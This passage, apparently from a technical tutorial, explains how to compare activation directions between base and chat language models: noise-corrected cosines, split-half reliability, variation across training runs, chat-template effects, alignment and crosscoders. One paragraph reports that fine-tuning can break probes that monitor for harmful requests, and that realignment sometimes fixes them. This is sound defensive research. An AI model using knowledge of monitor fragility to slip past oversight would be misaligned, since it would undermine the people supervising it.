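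The most specific check is to compute a concept's direction separately in each model and take the cosine between the two. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for a probe direction at several stages of training OLMo. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the post-trained models' directions at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reasoning training had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. This fits the suggestion that most rotation happens when a base model is first trained into an assistant.

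A cosine of 0.72 can't be taken at face value, though, because both directions are estimates. Two noisy estimates of the same direction will have a cosine below 1 even if the direction never moved. Suppose that the true directions are $a$ in the base model and $b$ in the chat model, and that the estimates are $\hat a = a + \varepsilon$ and $\hat b = b + \eta$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent noise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent noise is nearly perpendicular to everything else. It therefore makes the estimates longer but barely affects their dot product:

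$$\cos(\hat a, \hat b) \approx \frac{a \cdot b}{\sqrt{\|a\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|b\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\eta\|^2}} = \cos(a,b)\,\sqrt{r_a r_b}, \qquad r_a = \frac{\|a\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon\|^2},$$

with $r_b$ defined in the same way. Two independent estimates of $a$ from the base model have a dot product of about $\|a\|^2$, and each has a squared length of about $\|a\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon\|^2$. Their cosine is therefore $r_a$, which a researcher can measure by splitting the prompts into two halves and computing the direction from each. Rearranging gives

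$$\cos(a,b) \approx \frac{\cos(\hat a, \hat b)}{\sqrt{r_a r_b}}.$$

Suppose the observed cosine is 0.45. If the split-half cosine is 0.90 in both models, the corrected value is $0.45/0.90 = 0.50$, an angle of 60 degrees, so the direction did move a long way. If the split-half cosine is 0.50 in both, the corrected value is $0.45/0.50 = 0.90$, or 26 degrees, and most of the apparent rotation was noise.

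### When the correction is valid

The numerator and denominator must be estimated from the same number of prompts. If the cosine between models uses all the prompts but each split-half cosine compares estimates from half of them, the split-half values are too low and the correction is too large. The Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, converts a split-half value $r$ to the value for the full set. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this formula to adjust the reliability of scores estimated from half of the trials. In the illustration, it raises a split-half value of 0.50 to 0.67, which lowers the corrected cosine from 0.90 to 0.68.

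The noise in the two estimates must also be independent. It isn't if both models are given the same prompts, because an unusual prompt shifts both estimates the same way. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compared refusal directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before and after storing its weights at lower precision. With 8-bit weights, the cosine between the two directions was 0.9999, while the split-half cosine within either model was about 0.983. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.02, which is above the maximum possible cosine of 1. The near-perfect cosines among the post-trained OLMo models can't replace split-half values either, since similar models share much of their noise when given the same prompts.

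Splitting the prompts into halves A and B meets both conditions, because every direction is then estimated from the same number of prompts and no comparison uses the same prompts twice. The test takes the cosine between the base direction from A and the chat direction from B, and the cosine between the base direction from B and the chat direction from A. It averages the two and divides the result by the split-half cosines, which compare A with B inside each model.

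Researchers who have only the cosine from shared prompts can use Varshney's rule to infer a real change if that cosine is below the new model's own split-half cosine by more than twice the latter's spread over random splits. With 4-bit weights, the cosine was 0.965 and the split-half cosine was 0.980, with a spread of 0.005. The gap of 0.015 exceeded the threshold of 0.010, so the direction had moved. The rule is conservative and would miss a change of less than about 0.01 in the cosine.

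Dividing by a small, uncertain number is risky even if both conditions hold. In the illustration with split-half values of 0.50, measuring them as 0.40 would give a corrected cosine of 1.13. Li and Ni studied the correction in its original form, for correlations, and applied it to two scores of how hard images are to classify. The corrected correlations exceeded 1 in absolute value for 70 of 100 image classes. They proved that the correction's average squared error is infinite even if separate training runs supply the numerator and the denominator. They propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of each one's confidence interval.

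How much noise to expect depends on the concept. For a difference in means, Varshney gives the split-half cosine as

$$r \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4d/(n\rho^2)},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $n$ is the number of prompts per class before splitting, and $\rho$ is the distance between the class means divided by the scatter in a single coordinate. For refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, $\rho$ was between 33 and 61, so 256 prompts per class gave split-half values of 0.98 to 0.99. A subtler concept can be much worse. With 512 prompts per class in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives 0.76 for $\rho = 10$ and 0.22 for $\rho = 3$, and simulations matched both values to within 0.001. By the same reasoning, noise alone could have produced Nabi's average cosine of 0.453 only if $\rho$ had been about 3.

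### Would another training run give the same difference?

Even a perfectly measured difference may be an accident of one training run. Chen, Le and colleagues post-trained Qwen3-1.7B several times by each of three methods, mostly changing only the random seed. For each model they listed the 10,000 pairs of latents, one from layer 14 and one from layer 22, that were most strongly active together. The distance between two models is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of their lists:

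| Post-training | Distance from the base model | Distance between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| Preference optimisation (DPO), 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO), 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

Only supervised fine-tuning moved the model clearly further from its base than its reruns were from each other. The training was light, so the effects of full-scale preference optimisation or reinforcement learning might still be detectable. But the result does show that a small difference between one base model and one chat model may not be typical of the training method. Developers rarely release several runs of the same recipe, so outside researchers can usually make this comparison only for small models they train themselves.

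Recomputing the same model's list on a different GPU architecture changed it by about as much as a new seed did, so both models' activations should also be computed on the same architecture.

### Choosing the text

Subtraction requires both models to read identical tokens, so the first step is to check that their tokenizers split the text the same way. Small differences in the text can have large effects. In one experiment in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), truth directions computed with and without a full stop at the end of each sentence had a cosine similarity of only 0.47.

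The chat template makes it harder to choose test inputs. If both models receive it, the base model may be processing tokens that were absent from its pretraining data, and the difference between the models will then include its response to unfamiliar input. This is a serious problem because many features that look new in chat models are active mainly on template tokens. If neither model receives the template, the chat model may not behave like an assistant, and the test may miss what post-training changed. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B had similar activation structure at all depths on web text, but that their later layers were much less similar on prompts that test instruction-following.

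It makes sense to run every check on web text, on conversations with plain labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:", and on the same conversations in the chat template. If the pair passes on the first two and fails on the third, the base model's unfamiliarity with the template is a likely cause. Comparing the activations at the user's words, which are the same in both conversation formats, can help confirm this.

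### What to do when a check fails

The simplest response is to subtract only where the checks passed. This often means using the middle layers and ordinary text, without start tokens or template tokens. However, this may leave out the places where post-training had its largest effects.

If a rotation explains most of the failure, aligning the models before subtracting may help. Alignment is also a natural way to repair a monitor, such as a probe that detects harmful requests to a deployed model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning often made a base-model probe unreliable even though the information it relied on usually survived, and that realigning the activations without labels sometimes fixed the probe.

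Alignment can erase the post-training change being studied. Suppose post-training turned one feature by 20 degrees into a direction that nothing else used. An orthogonal map could turn it back, and the difference would vanish. A general linear map could hide even more. If post-training had doubled a feature's strength from 4 to 8, the map could double that axis and leave a difference of zero. The safer choice is therefore an orthogonal map fitted on text where the change should be absent, such as web pages in a study of refusal. But a map fitted on web pages may be wrong for conversations.

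A joint dictionary, such as a crosscoder, does not require the two models to share coordinates, but training one takes much more computation than the checks do. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained one crosscoder on a base model and its supervised fine-tuned version, and another on the same base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning. In both crosscoders, most latents had vectors of about equal length in the two models. The BatchTopK version that Minder and colleagues recommend avoids most false chat-only latents, but the angle between each latent's two vectors still needs checking.

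Another test compares relationships between directions inside each model, which stay the same if the whole basis rotates. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* computed a truth direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's citizenship or a product's manufacturer, and compared how those directions were arranged relative to one another in base and chat models. After a correction for noise, the agreement was 0.98 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B. This comparison can show that post-training moved concepts relative to each other, but a high score does not justify subtraction, because the whole basis may have rotated.

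If none of these is workable, researchers can compare the models' next-token probabilities. Both models use the same vocabulary, so this comparison requires no shared basis. *Sparse but Critical* uses token-by-token shifts in these probabilities to study reinforcement learning. Researchers can use such shifts to find the tokens where post-training changed the model's predictions. Those tokens are also good places to examine the network's internals with a method that doesn't depend on subtraction.
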